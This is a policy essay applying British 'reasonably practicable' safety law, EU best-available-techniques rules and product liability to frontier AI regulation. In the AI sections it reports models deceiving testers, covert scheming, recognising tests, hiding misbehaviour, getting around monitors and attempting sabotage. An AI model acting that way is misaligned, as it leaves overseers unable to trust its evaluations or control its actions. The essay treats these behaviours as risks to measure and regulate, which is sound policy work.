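The radiation dose targets show how the ratchet can work through numerical targets. ONR starts from the broadly acceptable risk of death, 1 in a million a year, and applies the standard assumption that each sievert of radiation adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, however small the dose. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.02 millisieverts a year for a member of the public near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. ONR says inspectors should stop pressing for improvements once the target is met, but Fingleton found that companies and inspectors treat it as something to achieve. Regulators lowered the dose targets in 2006 because the industry's average doses had fallen, although their estimates of the danger had not changed significantly.

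Fingleton attributes much of this to incentives. A company often expects arguing with the regulator to cost more than the extra precaution, and a regulator may call a proposal inadequate without saying what would be adequate. But the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility.

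The review proposed that the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, and that regulators treat broadly acceptable risks as already low enough unless they have strong reasons not to. It also proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate", taking account of the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm and the cost. The new test would also consider whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity, which the present test largely leaves out. The factory could then argue that a valve costing 2.6 times its benefit was unnecessary, but it could still lose because the proposal doesn't set a fixed ratio of cost to benefit.

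### What the government has changed

The first response came on 26 November 2025, when the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) published a set of principles drawn up with the industry and regulators. DESNZ's *Ways of Working* (2025) covers both ALARP and best available techniques . An overarching principle asks companies and regulators to look at all the risks of a site together and to direct their effort at real harm. Nine supporting principles ask them to:

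1. keep an open mind about how a company demonstrates compliance;
2. understand how each side reaches its decisions;
3. distinguish regulators' guidance from legal requirements;
4. start discussions early and continue them regularly;
5. involve the right people, with clear responsibilities;
6. communicate clearly;
7. respect earlier decisions unless circumstances have changed;
8. supervise their own staff and processes;
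9. provide ways to obtain a second opinion or raise a concern.

Most of this is ordinary good management, but the part about evidence is more substantial. DESNZ wants both sides to agree when "enough evidence is enough", and suggests that a company needs less evidence when a risk is hard to distinguish from those people accept in everyday life. It also warns against combining so many cautious assumptions that the calculated risk bears little relation to the real one. The principles add no requirements and don't change the legal duties, so a company that relies on them still has to satisfy the statute.

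The UK government published its full response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), in March 2026. Ministers accepted "the principle" of all 47 recommendations and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary timing. The wording left room for changes. Fingleton wanted to replace gross disproportion, but the government said it would define the term in legislation, after a consultation meant to ensure that workers and the public kept the same level of protection. It also promised an expert panel to clarify how the nuclear industry should apply the tolerability framework. The panel may not revise the framework, the legal dose limits or the assumption that every dose carries some risk.

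At the end of September 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress and that some clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late. By then, ONR had published a policy on good practice, which confirms that the concept comes from regulators and that the law does not prescribe it.

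American regulators are going further. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". American companies would still have to stay below fixed dose limits, but would no longer have a general duty to go lower where they could.

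### The objections

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that Fingleton's review asserts that the industry is over-cautious without making the evidence easy to check. The review says it does not reference consultation responses or the evidence for its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly. The objection applies less to its argument about radiation targets, since anyone can repeat the calculation. But the filters, the ramp and the £94 million saving are examples chosen by a review that set out to speed up construction, so they cannot show how often regulators demand too much.

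Stirling and Johnstone also complain that the review neglects very unlikely accidents with severe consequences. Fingleton acknowledges that some safety targets reflect the potential for a major accident, and asks for a review of all of them. But the clearest evidence of excess is about tiny radiation doses during normal operation, where more spending adds almost no safety. That evidence is much less useful for judging whether companies spend too much on preventing a reactor disaster, or how cautious a regulator should be with any technology whose worst failures are rare and severe.

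The Health and Safety at Work Act covers far more than nuclear power. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, warns that replacing gross disproportion could change the test for every high-hazard industry under the Act. The government has described its planned definition as help for nuclear employers, and could confine the change to them. If it doesn't, chemical plants and other dangerous sites could have a weaker duty because of evidence almost entirely from nuclear power.

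## Applying the "reasonably practicable" test to an advanced AI model

A British company that trains an advanced AI model probably already has a duty to protect the public from it so far as is reasonably practicable. Parliament imposed the duty in 1974 with factories and building sites in mind, but the wording does not depend on the technology. Working out what the duty requires is much harder, because the method used to decide whether a factory needed a shut-off valve relies on estimates that nobody can yet make with confidence for AI.

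### Whether the 1974 Act covers an AI developer

Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 protects non-employees whom an employer's business may affect. According to HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, the section applies if there is an employer or self-employed person, somebody else's health or safety is at risk, and the risk arises from the conduct of the business. An AI developer's business is training, testing and running models, so a developer with staff in Britain seems to qualify. This is less clear once a customer has downloaded the model and runs it elsewhere. HSE treats control over the work and the place where it happens as very important, though not always decisive.

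The section 3 duty covers only health and safety, so an AI agent that deletes a company's code or empties its bank account falls outside it unless somebody's health suffers too. The Act also applies mainly within Great Britain, so it probably does not cover a model that an American company trains and runs in America. That would exclude most of the leading developers, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

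A prosecution can succeed even if nobody has been hurt. In the Science Museum case of 1993, inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two of the museum's cooling towers. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Steyn held that the ordinary meaning of "risks" includes a possibility of danger, and that a narrower reading would severely weaken a central part of the Act.

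The risk must still be real. In *R v Porter* (2008), the Court of Appeal set aside the conviction of a headmaster whose pupil had died after an accident on playground steps. According to New Law Journal's *Tort* (2008), the court held that the risk must not be "fanciful or hypothetical" and that no single test separates real risks from fanciful ones. Later that year, in the House of Lords' decision in *R v Chargot*, Lord Hope likewise excluded risks that are "trivial or fanciful".

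A jury would have to decide whether an AI catastrophe is a real risk or a fanciful one. The risk was easier to prove in the museum's case, because a laboratory can test water for bacteria and doctors know what the bacteria do. A test in which a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen would be similar evidence. The evidence on loss of control is weaker. Researchers have caught models deceiving their testers, but no such behaviour is known to have caused a disaster, and experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

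A developer could not escape liability merely by showing that it had not expected the danger. In the Court of Appeal case *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), a small company had installed the electrical parts of a pair of heavy steel gates outside a block of flats. A nine-year-old boy reached through the gap beside a pillar and pressed the exit button on the other side, and the opening gates crushed him to death. The trial judge stopped the case against the company, partly because he thought the risk was not foreseeable.

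The Court of Appeal revived the prosecution. It held that a risk is a present danger, whether or not anyone has noticed it, so the prosecution had to prove only that the danger existed and was more than trivial or fanciful, not that the company had caused the accident. Foreseeability may become relevant afterwards, when the company tries to show that it could not reasonably have done more. Industry custom did not excuse the company from answering the charge either. The head of a large gate supplier had testified that installers commonly put the button on the pillar, but the judges saw no reason to think the custom extended to pillars with a gap wide enough for a child.

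The Act is easier to enforce after an accident than before one. Lord Hope explained in *Chargot* that when somebody is injured at work, the injury is usually enough to establish a prima facie breach, and the employer has to justify its conduct. When nobody has been injured, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer fell short. That is difficult if the danger lies inside a model that its makers do not fully understand. For the worst AI risks, a prosecution after the event would be of little use.

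### What the regulators have done

HSE accepts that the Act covers AI, because the Act sets objectives without prescribing how to achieve them and so applies whatever technology a business uses. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates HSE's statement of this position to January 2026. Employers must assess any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, including its exposure to cyberattack, and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE hopes eventually to treat AI risk like any other, and planned to publish new guidance in 2026/27.

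Most of the statement is about AI in workplaces and in machinery that employers buy. It also mentions HSE's role in protecting "people and places", which might extend to a laboratory whose model endangers the public, but it does not discuss that case. HSE describes the scope of section 3 as "very broad" and chooses which breaches to pursue according to its priorities, so a developer might owe the duty for years without being inspected.

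New South Wales has gone further by writing AI into its safety statute. The amending Act, which received assent on 18 February 2026, defines a "digital work system" as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, a business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its digital systems do not put workers' health and safety at risk. Under a separate duty for systems that allocate work, the business must consider whether the system causes excessive workloads, performance targets or surveillance, or unlawful discrimination.

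These duties had not started by the middle of 2026. Union officials will gain the power to demand help inspecting a digital system they suspect of breaching the law. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that the state must first consult on guidelines for this power. The remaining changes can begin no earlier than a month after the guidelines appear.

The amendments may add little to the duty itself. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws* quotes the state's treasurer as saying the bill would "put beyond doubt" that existing safety law covered digital systems. The law firm also reports that many commentators considered the existing duty broad enough. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, took the same view of existing duties in guidance released on 23 July 2026, according to Thomsons' *AI at work*. In October,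 a review of the national model laws called for a strategy on AI. But the risks from the review listed in ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) are again surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and workers' loss of control over their jobs.

The New South Wales amendments concern employers who use AI on their own staff. They do not change the older duty to protect people other than workers, which is the duty that would apply to a dangerous model. A legislature that wants to cover AI developers would do better to name them and the public they endanger than to add "artificial intelligence" to a list of workplace hazards.

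### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a developer accepts that it owes the duty and tries to work out what it must spend. The AI figures below are hypothetical. Its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 10 million people, such as a pandemic someone starts with the model's help. A proposed safety measure would cut that chance by a tenth.

Multiplying 10 million deaths by 1 in 10,000 gives 1,000 expected deaths a year, of which the measure would avert 100. At £2 million per death averted, the benefit is £200 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer may omit the measure only if it costs more than £2 billion a year.

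Few safety measures cost that much to carry out, but one that delayed the model's release might. HSE counts profit lost while a plant is shut as part of the cost of a precaution, and a developer would presumably want profit lost to a delay counted too. The more money the model was expected to make, the easier it would be to argue that delay was grossly disproportionate. This is awkward because the test is supposed to ignore what a company can afford.

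The ceiling depends directly on the assumed chance of the event:

| Chance of the event each year | Expected deaths a year | Deaths averted by the measure | Most the developer must spend a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | £20 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | £200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | £2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | £20 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | £200 billion |

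For the solvent tank, halving the engineer's estimates reversed the result. For the AI model, the estimates could differ by a factor of 10,000, and informed people could defend figures at either end. Averaging them does not help much, because if a court gave each row equal weight, nine-tenths of the resulting ceiling of about £44 billion would come from the last row. The middle row gives a ceiling of £2 billion. Nothing in the case law indicates whether a judge should use the average, the middle or the most pessimistic figure.

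The burden of proof provides a partial answer. The National Coal Board lost in *Edwards* because it had not compared the risk with the cost. A developer that pleaded total ignorance of the risk would be in a similar position, because it could hardly prove that a cost was grossly disproportionate to a risk it had not estimated. This is a reason to require cheap and moderately expensive measures whatever the true probability is, but it doesn't help a court decide whether to require a measure that costs £5 billion.

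### Whether the risk is tolerable

HSE's limits on individual risk make the imagined model look safe. If the victims could be anywhere in the world, the average person's chance of dying in the event is about 1 in 8 million a year, well below the 1 in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable. If all the victims were in Britain, the average British resident's risk would be about 1 in 70,000 a year, which is in the tolerable band. Neither figure reflects that the 10 million people would die in a single event.

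HSE's criterion for risk to society is meant for that problem, but its result depends on how one extends it. Taken literally, it sets the same limit, 1 in 5,000 a year, for every accident that kills 50 or more people. The AI event has a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, so it passes, even though it would kill 10 million people rather than 50.

It makes more sense to lower the permitted frequency as the number of deaths rises. If the limit falls in proportion, an event that kills 10 million people should have a yearly chance of no more than 1 in a billion. The imagined model's yearly chance is 100,000 times this limit, and even the most optimistic chance in the table is 1,000 times the limit. The proposed measure would hardly matter, since the developer would need 110 such measures, each removing a tenth of the remaining chance, to get below the limit.

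Proportional scaling is an assumption, and HSE did not design its criterion for events of this size. The limit should arguably be even stricter, because a country can recover from an explosion at a chemical plant but might not recover from the loss of millions of people. It should arguably be looser if the model were likely to save many lives, but even a limit 100 times looser would rule out every row of the table.

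The limit can also conflict with the cost test. Eliminating the risk would prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year, which at a factor of 10 justifies spending up to £20 billion. A company that stood to lose more than that by withholding the model could argue that withholding it was not reasonably practicable, even though the risk was 100,000 times the limit.

### Measures with unknown effects

The example also assumed that the measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. The engineer at the solvent factory could look up how often shut-off valves fail. AI researchers can instead measure how a technique changes a model's behaviour in tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that one training method reduced scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. This does not show that the method makes a catastrophe ten times less likely, because the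 remaining cases may be the dangerous ones, or the model may behave better only because it recognises the tests.

If the event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, a measure that halved that chance would justify spending £10 billion a year. A measure with no effect would justify no spending, and one that taught the model to hide its misbehaviour could do harm while appearing to work. Measures may also overlap. If two filters each stop a tenth of dangerous requests, but mostly the same ones, buying both is little better than buying one.

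A developer can compare safety measures without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose two measures cost the same, and one removes twice as much of the risk as the other. That measure is the better choice whether the chance of the event is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and whether the event would kill thousands or billions. The developer still has to estimate how the measures compare, which is difficult but easier than estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened. It can use the comparison to decide what to do first, but not to decide when it has done enough.

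### Harm without an upper limit

The figure of ten million deaths was arbitrary. If the event would kill everyone alive, the same measure would avert 80,000 expected deaths a year, and the ceiling would rise to £1.6 trillion, about half of Britain's annual economic output. The Treasury's value of a life is meant for small reductions in risk, not for the end of the society that would pay for the measure. If one also counts the people who would otherwise have been born, the loss has no obvious upper limit.

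Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on AI safety at the University of York, want AI developers to borrow more from established safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they observe that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity of the risk seem infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases this difficulty, because the person responsible for the risk might still choose to release the system once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement they bring.

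The suggestion fails as arithmetic. If the harm is infinite, any measure that makes it even slightly less likely has an infinite benefit. A finite cost divided by an infinite benefit is zero, which is below any disproportion factor, so no precaution could be grossly disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt all of them, including never releasing the model, and could not rank them, because they would all be worth the same.

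The law would exclude some of these cases before any calculation, because a fanciful risk does not trigger the duty. But if the harm is infinite, a developer's obligation would jump from nothing to everything as soon as a jury thought the risk just barely real rather than just barely fanciful. Capping the harm at the world's present population makes the calculation possible again, but it treats extinction as no worse than the deaths it involves.

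The claim is more persuasive as a point about procedure. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to struggle with AI, and their own example uses no figures. In it, a model's training data contains dangerous information about weapons that the developer cannot completely remove. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds a further method because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. HSE lets most employers take a similar approach, without formal cost-benefit analysis. A developer that followed these steps would know more about its model, and a regulator could check the record for obvious gaps.

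It would still need some basis for stopping. In most industries that basis is established good practice, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI lacks such standards. They leave the final decision on the remaining risk to the "risk owner", who in practice is often the developer. At a nuclear or chemical plant, the owner makes that decision under a regulator's supervision and within limits set by others. An AI company that decides for itself how much risk of extinction is acceptable is accepting that risk on behalf of everyone else.

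### Risk thresholds for AI

A government could set such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed something close to this when companies seemed to have no clear limit on the risk they would accept. In that paper, a risk threshold limits how likely a given harm may be, as HSE's limits do. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

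They recommended that companies choose the risk threshold first and work backwards. The company would trace how a model might lead to the harm, identify the capabilities that would push the risk over the threshold, and choose safeguards to keep it below. Everyday decisions would rest mainly on the capability thresholds, because testers can measure capabilities much more reliably than risks. The risk threshold would inform decisions but not settle them, at least until risk estimates improved.

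Koessler and colleagues thought that a limit fixed in advance would make it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its new model posed, but would also tempt companies to produce low estimates of that risk. The right limit depends on how one weighs a model's benefits, the cost of safeguards and the uncertainty about both, and they thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set it.

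The illustrative model supports much of this. Its spending ceiling varied by a factor of 10,000, but it failed the proportionally scaled limit at every probability in the table. A crude estimate can show that a risk is far above a limit even when it is useless for deciding whether to spend £200 million or £20 billion. It is much less useful for showing that a risk is safely below the limit. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of individual parts, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model.

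Companies have adopted capability thresholds more readily than the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could base these on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. Two years later, Feakins and colleagues describe the levels at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in terms of capabilities that call for safeguards, and find that the vast majority of safety analyses in the field are qualitative. The EU's Code of Practice requires providers to judge each risk against criteria set beforehand. This makes it harder to change the criteria after seeing the test results, but providers still choose their own.

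A British court would not have to accept the capability thresholds a developer had chosen. A developer that stayed within them would have evidence of a careful process, but it would still have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Without a public limit on the risk, the court would have to decide how much danger the thresholds allowed and whether that was too much.

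## How best available techniques are determined

A British court decides what was reasonably practicable for one company, often after somebody has been hurt. Under EU pollution law, officials, engineers and campaigners make a similar judgement in advance for a whole industry. They compare plants, agree which techniques work best and determine the emission levels that plants using those techniques can reach. Permit authorities then use those levels to set limits for each plant.

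The law behind this system is the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, which the EU revised in 2024. The revised directive covers about 37,000 industrial installations, including power stations and cement works, as well as 38,500 pig and poultry farms, according to the European Environment Agency.

### "Best", "available" and "techniques"

Article 3(10) of the directive describes BAT as the "most effective and advanced stage" in the development of an industry's activities, as long as the techniques are practical enough to base permit limits on. It then defines "best", "available" and "techniques" separately. The amended text appears in the *FAQs* of EU-BRITE, the European Commission's office in Seville that coordinates the work.

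"Techniques" include both the technology and how an operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and dismantles the plant. Even an excellent filter would not qualify if nobody cleaned it. An AI law with the same wording would cover how a company trains, monitors and withdraws a model.

A technique is "available" only if it has been developed far enough for the industry concerned to adopt it, and if adopting it makes technical and financial sense. This excludes methods that work only in a laboratory. This part of the definition also takes costs and advantages into account, but it refers to the sector, so a company can't argue that its own lack of money makes a technique unavailable. The technique doesn't have to be in use in the EU already, provided that it is "reasonably accessible to the operator". Use abroad therefore counts, whereas German law leaves that point unsettled.

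"Best" means the most effective in achieving "a high general level of protection" for the environment as a whole. Considering the whole environment matters because a technique can clean the air by producing contaminated water. The 2024 revision added human health and climate protection to the definition.

### From factory data to binding conclusions

The Commission must organise an exchange of information with national governments, industry, environmental and health groups and, since 2024, the European Chemicals Agency. Each industry has a technical working group that carries out most of this work. These groups can be large and lopsided. The one for waste incineration had 126 representatives from member states, 113 from industry and 9 from non-governmental organisations, according to Envirotech Online.

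Plant operators fill in questionnaires about their performance. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (European Commission, 2012) lists what the exchange must cover, including short- and long-term average emissions, raw materials, water, energy, waste, and whether each technique is economically and technically viable. For waste incineration, the group gathered data from hundreds of working plants.

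EU-BRITE uses the results to write a reference document. For each candidate technique, the document covers the environmental benefits, side effects and costs, the kinds of plant that can use it, and some examples. It uses general names such as "Low-NOx Burner" rather than brand names. The document only describes techniques and does not oblige anyone to use them.

The binding part is a chapter called the BAT conclusions. A forum of governments, industry and campaign groups gives its opinion on the draft, a committee of member states votes, and the Commission adopts the text. For waste gases in the chemical industry, the forum gave its opinion in May 2022 and the Commission adopted the conclusions that December. Existing plants then usually have four years to comply.

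Even the conclusions leave the choice of technique open. A chemical company may use an unlisted technique if it protects the environment at least as well as the listed ones. The company must still meet the emission level, which the conclusions normally give as a range because the same technique performs differently at different plants.

### From a measurement to a permit limit

Suppose a chemical plant has a furnace that emits nitrogen oxides. The furnace and its emission range are hypothetical, but the measuring rules come from the European Commission's conclusions on chemical waste gas in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2427* (2022).

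An inspector finds 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre of dry gas, at a standard temperature and pressure. The gas contains 6% oxygen. Ordinary air is about 21% oxygen, so a high reading means that extra air has diluted the pollution. For furnaces that heat indirectly, the conclusions therefore convert every measurement to what it would be at 3% oxygen:

**Corrected value = measured value × (21 − 3) ÷ (21 − measured oxygen)**

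For this furnace, that gives 80 × 18 ÷ 15, or 96 milligrams. Without the correction, an operator could improve its figures by blowing more air through the chimney.

Now suppose that similar furnaces using the best available techniques emit between 40 and 100 milligrams. Under the old rules, an authority could set the limit at 100, and the company would not have to change anything. *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), the European Union law that revised those rules, criticises authorities for choosing the laxest end of the range, because doing so put environmental protection at risk and discouraged companies from doing better.

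Under the revised rules, the operator must study whether its plant can reach the strictest end of the emission range, and the authority must set the strictest limit the plant can achieve. If the operator shows that a catalytic system would cut the furnace's emissions to 55 milligrams at best, the limit is 55. For periodic checks, the inspector normally averages three consecutive samples of at least half an hour each. Readings of 50, 58 and 54 average 54, so the plant complies even though one sample exceeded the limit.

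An authority can allow emissions above the range if reaching it would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. The disproportion must result from the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics, so a company cannot obtain an exemption merely because the equipment is expensive for everyone. The authority has to publish its reasons and reconsider the exemption at least every four years. The revision also requires the Commission to set a standard method for comparing costs with benefits.

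Cost is therefore considered twice, first when the working group decides what is viable for the industry and again when a plant asks for an exemption. This is more orderly than asking each company to decide what is reasonably practicable, because most of the argument happens once, in front of competitors and campaigners who know the technology.

### A slow cycle

The European Environmental Bureau's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024) found an average of 12.2 years between the date of the factory data and the date when plants had to meet the resulting conclusions. The Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, was campaigning for a faster process, but the official timetable is also slow. The revised directive sets a target of reviewing each document every eight years and limits the exchange of information to four years. Plants then usually have four years to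 comply, so the two stages can take eight years, not counting the time for adoption.

The revision will take effect gradually. Existing plants can generally stay under the old rules until new conclusions appear or an authority updates their permit, with a final deadline of 12 years. In February 2026, experts met to finalise the first conclusions under the new rules, which cover ceramics (EU-BRITE, 2026). EU-BRITE's *News* also records that work began on steel in March and on battery gigafactories in June. The batteries project is an encouraging precedent for AI because the battery industry is still taking shape.

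The EU's evaluation found that the old directive was not dynamic enough. The revision tries to bring in "emerging techniques", which are promising but not yet commercially developed. A new innovation centre will assess those that have at least been demonstrated in realistic conditions. An authority may exempt a plant from some requirements for up to 30 months to test an emerging technique, and may allow six years to reach the emission levels associated with it. In July 2026, a committee of member states also approved guidance that permits partial reviews of reference documents, according to Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026).

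Other parts of the revision may not last. The governments' negotiating position from June, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would remove the compulsory audits of factories' environmental management systems and the plans for moving to climate-neutral production.

### Whether emissions fell

The European Environment Agency credits BAT with reducing chemical pollution and cites several studies that link the two. BAT's share of the reduction is harder to establish because factories also close, change fuels and respond to other laws.

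The OECD's *Best Available Techniques (BAT) for Preventing and Controlling Industrial Pollution* (2019) examined sulphur dioxide and dust from copper and aluminium production in Chile, the EU and the United States. It drew no definite conclusion about the effect of any of their policies, because there was too little information about individual plants and their limits, and some requirements were too recent. So it was hard to show what the policies had achieved, even for pollutants that instruments can measure at the chimney.

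### A draft for alignment

A legislature that wanted the same system for AI could start from something like this:

1. The best available alignment techniques are the most effective ways of training, testing, monitoring, restricting and withdrawing a model that developers can apply to models of similar ability.
2. The authority states their performance as rates of specified failures, on specified tests and under specified conditions, with the uncertainty of each figure.
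3. Every developer of a covered model gives the authority its results, including those of techniques that failed. The authority publishes what it can without revealing trade secrets or helping attackers.
4. The authority revises its conclusions at least once a year, and sooner if a new model behaves in ways that the existing data do not cover.
5. The conclusions apply only to models no more capable than those in the data.

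The second point is the most difficult because researchers have no agreed unit of alignment. A milligram of dust means the same in every factory, and doctors can study what it does to people's lungs. An authority could count how often a model deceives its user on a set of tasks, but the result would depend heavily on the tasks. A model that deceives the user in 5 out of 100 difficult tasks has a failure rate of 5%. If the developer adds 900 easy tasks on which the model never does so, the rate falls to 0.5%. The easy tasks dilute the failure rate just as blowing air through a chimney dilutes the measured emissions, and no formula corrects for them.

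The authority could set the tasks itself and keep some of them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It would still struggle to measure rare failures. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests, the authority can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 attempts. Confirming a limit of one failure in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million tests, and even those results would be misleading if the model detected that it was being tested.

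BAT emission levels also apply only under "normal operating conditions", which exclude events such as start-ups and breakdowns. Unusual conditions may matter most for alignment. A model that behaves well with ordinary users could still fail when an attacker manipulates it, or when it gains unexpected access to a system.

The authority would also have few developers to compare, perhaps 5 to 15 companies, as under the EU's Code of Practice, rather than hundreds of similar plants. The European Environmental Bureau points to an American method that bases the minimum standard for existing plants on the average of the best-performing 12%, where there are more than 30 plants. Twelve per cent of 15 companies is fewer than two, so one laboratory's methods would become the standard for its competitors, who could reasonably object that the methods suited only that laboratory's models. The authority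 could treat each model as a separate data point, but models from the same company often share training methods and weaknesses.

The small number of AI developers would also make confidentiality harder to protect. Under the revised directive, confidential business information goes only to the Commission and to officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Everyone else normally receives anonymised data. If anonymity would make the information exchange useless, representatives of campaign groups and industry associations can see more after signing a non-disclosure agreement too. Anonymity would offer little protection to an AI developer with four or five serious rivals, because those rivals could probably guess whose results they were reading.

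The directive's practice of describing techniques without brand names may be more useful. An authority could report, without publishing the code, that a certain kind of monitoring caught 80% of attempted sabotage. It would need staff who could check the claim, and many of the people with the right experience work for the developers. The Bureau complains that some governments have let industry employees sit in their delegations to the working groups, and an AI authority would be under pressure to do the same. It should at least require developers to provide the data, since the Bureau also complains that the directive's present process depends on operators' goodwill.

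Even an annual review might be too slow for AI. With the 12.2-year delay that the Bureau found, a standard taking effect at the end of 2026 would rest on data from 2014, almost three years before researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. AI developers would not need four years to comply, because they don't have to rebuild a factory and could often apply a new technique to the next model they train. The Bureau's proposed fallback, which would automatically tighten existing limits by a set percentage if a review of an industry ran late, could also help. But an automatic cut in the permitted failure rate might reward AI developers for making the tests easier to pass.

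A faster cycle wouldn't solve the problem that the fifth point of the draft addresses. When a filter works at one cement plant, engineers have good reason to expect it to work at a similar one, because the dust is the same. But the next AI model may differ from the last in ways that make existing safeguards less effective, such as recognising a test or finding a way around a monitor. The authority's data would always describe older models. Limiting the conclusions to models of similar ability accounts for this, but it leaves developers without an official standard when they release something more capable. A developer would then have to make its own case to the authority, much as a factory must when it wants to test an emerging technique.

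### When the best is not good enough

Comparing techniques always identifies a best one. If the most effective alignment technique prevents 30% of dangerous behaviour and the others prevent 10%, the first is the best available. A developer that used it would comply, although most of the dangerous behaviour would remain.

The directive's definition of "best" requires a *high* level of protection but doesn't specify how high, and the working groups derive their ranges from what existing plants achieve, so the requirement may not exclude a poor technique. BAT conclusions can still reject a technique that an industry uses. The Bureau calls this a "negative BAT" and gives the example of chlorine production, where the conclusions require plans for decommissioning old plants that use mercury. But chlorine producers already had other methods to switch to.

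Article 18 of the directive deals with this weakness. EU law sets environmental quality standards, such as the permitted concentration of a pollutant in the air or in a river. If meeting one requires more than the best available techniques can achieve, the authority must add further permit conditions to reduce the plant's contribution, such as a lower emission limit, a cap on total pollution, or a restriction on the plant's operation or capacity. Using the best techniques is therefore the minimum, and a plant that does so may still have to run less. The authority also cannot grant a cost exemption that would put a quality standard at risk.

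Quality standards also deal with the combined pollution from several sources. Ten factories on the same river could each use the best techniques and together kill the fish. Similarly, the combined risk from ten AI models could be unacceptable even if the risk from each one seemed acceptable. An AI law with a provision like Article 18 could let the authority limit what the models may do, or how many people may use them, even if every developer had adopted the best techniques.

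The authority would need a standard to enforce. Officials can test water downstream of a factory against a legal limit, but they can't measure the risk of an AI catastrophe this way. An AI quality standard would therefore probably have to limit dangerous capabilities instead, which testers can measure more directly.

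## What the development-risks defence requires a producer to prove

Lawyers call product liability strict because the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. The development-risks defence protects a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. AI developers have an interest in this defence because they often cannot find their models' flaws before release.

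### Thalidomide and the 1985 compromise

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A sharp knife passes this test because everyone expects a knife to cut, but a knife whose blade flies off its handle does not. The producer's care is irrelevant, so even the most careful bottler is liable if a bottle explodes in a customer's hand.

Europe's legislators struggled to decide whether a producer should also pay for dangers unknown to science. *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024) traces the defence to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that doctors prescribed to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies were born with malformations. The European Commission's first draft of a liability directive, in 1976, would have made producers pay even for defects that nobody could have detected. Three years later the European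 Parliament proposed exempting producers from liability for such defects. The governments disagreed, so the 1985 directive included the defence but let each country remove it.

Supporters of the defence argued that producers could not insure against unknown dangers and would hold back new products. But the defence left a gap in the protection that the thalidomide disaster had prompted. In 1978 a British royal commission on compensation for injury, chaired by Lord Pearson, had warned that such a gap might leave the victims of another thalidomide without compensation.

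### What the producer must prove

Under the 1985 directive, a producer that relies on the defence has to establish:

1. the date on which it put the product into circulation;
2. the state of scientific and technical knowledge on that date;
3. that this knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The leading case on the second point is *Commission v United Kingdom (Judgment)* (C-300/95), which the European Court of Justice decided on 29 May 1997. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence depends on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission complained that this wording excused producers who had merely been as careful as their competitors.

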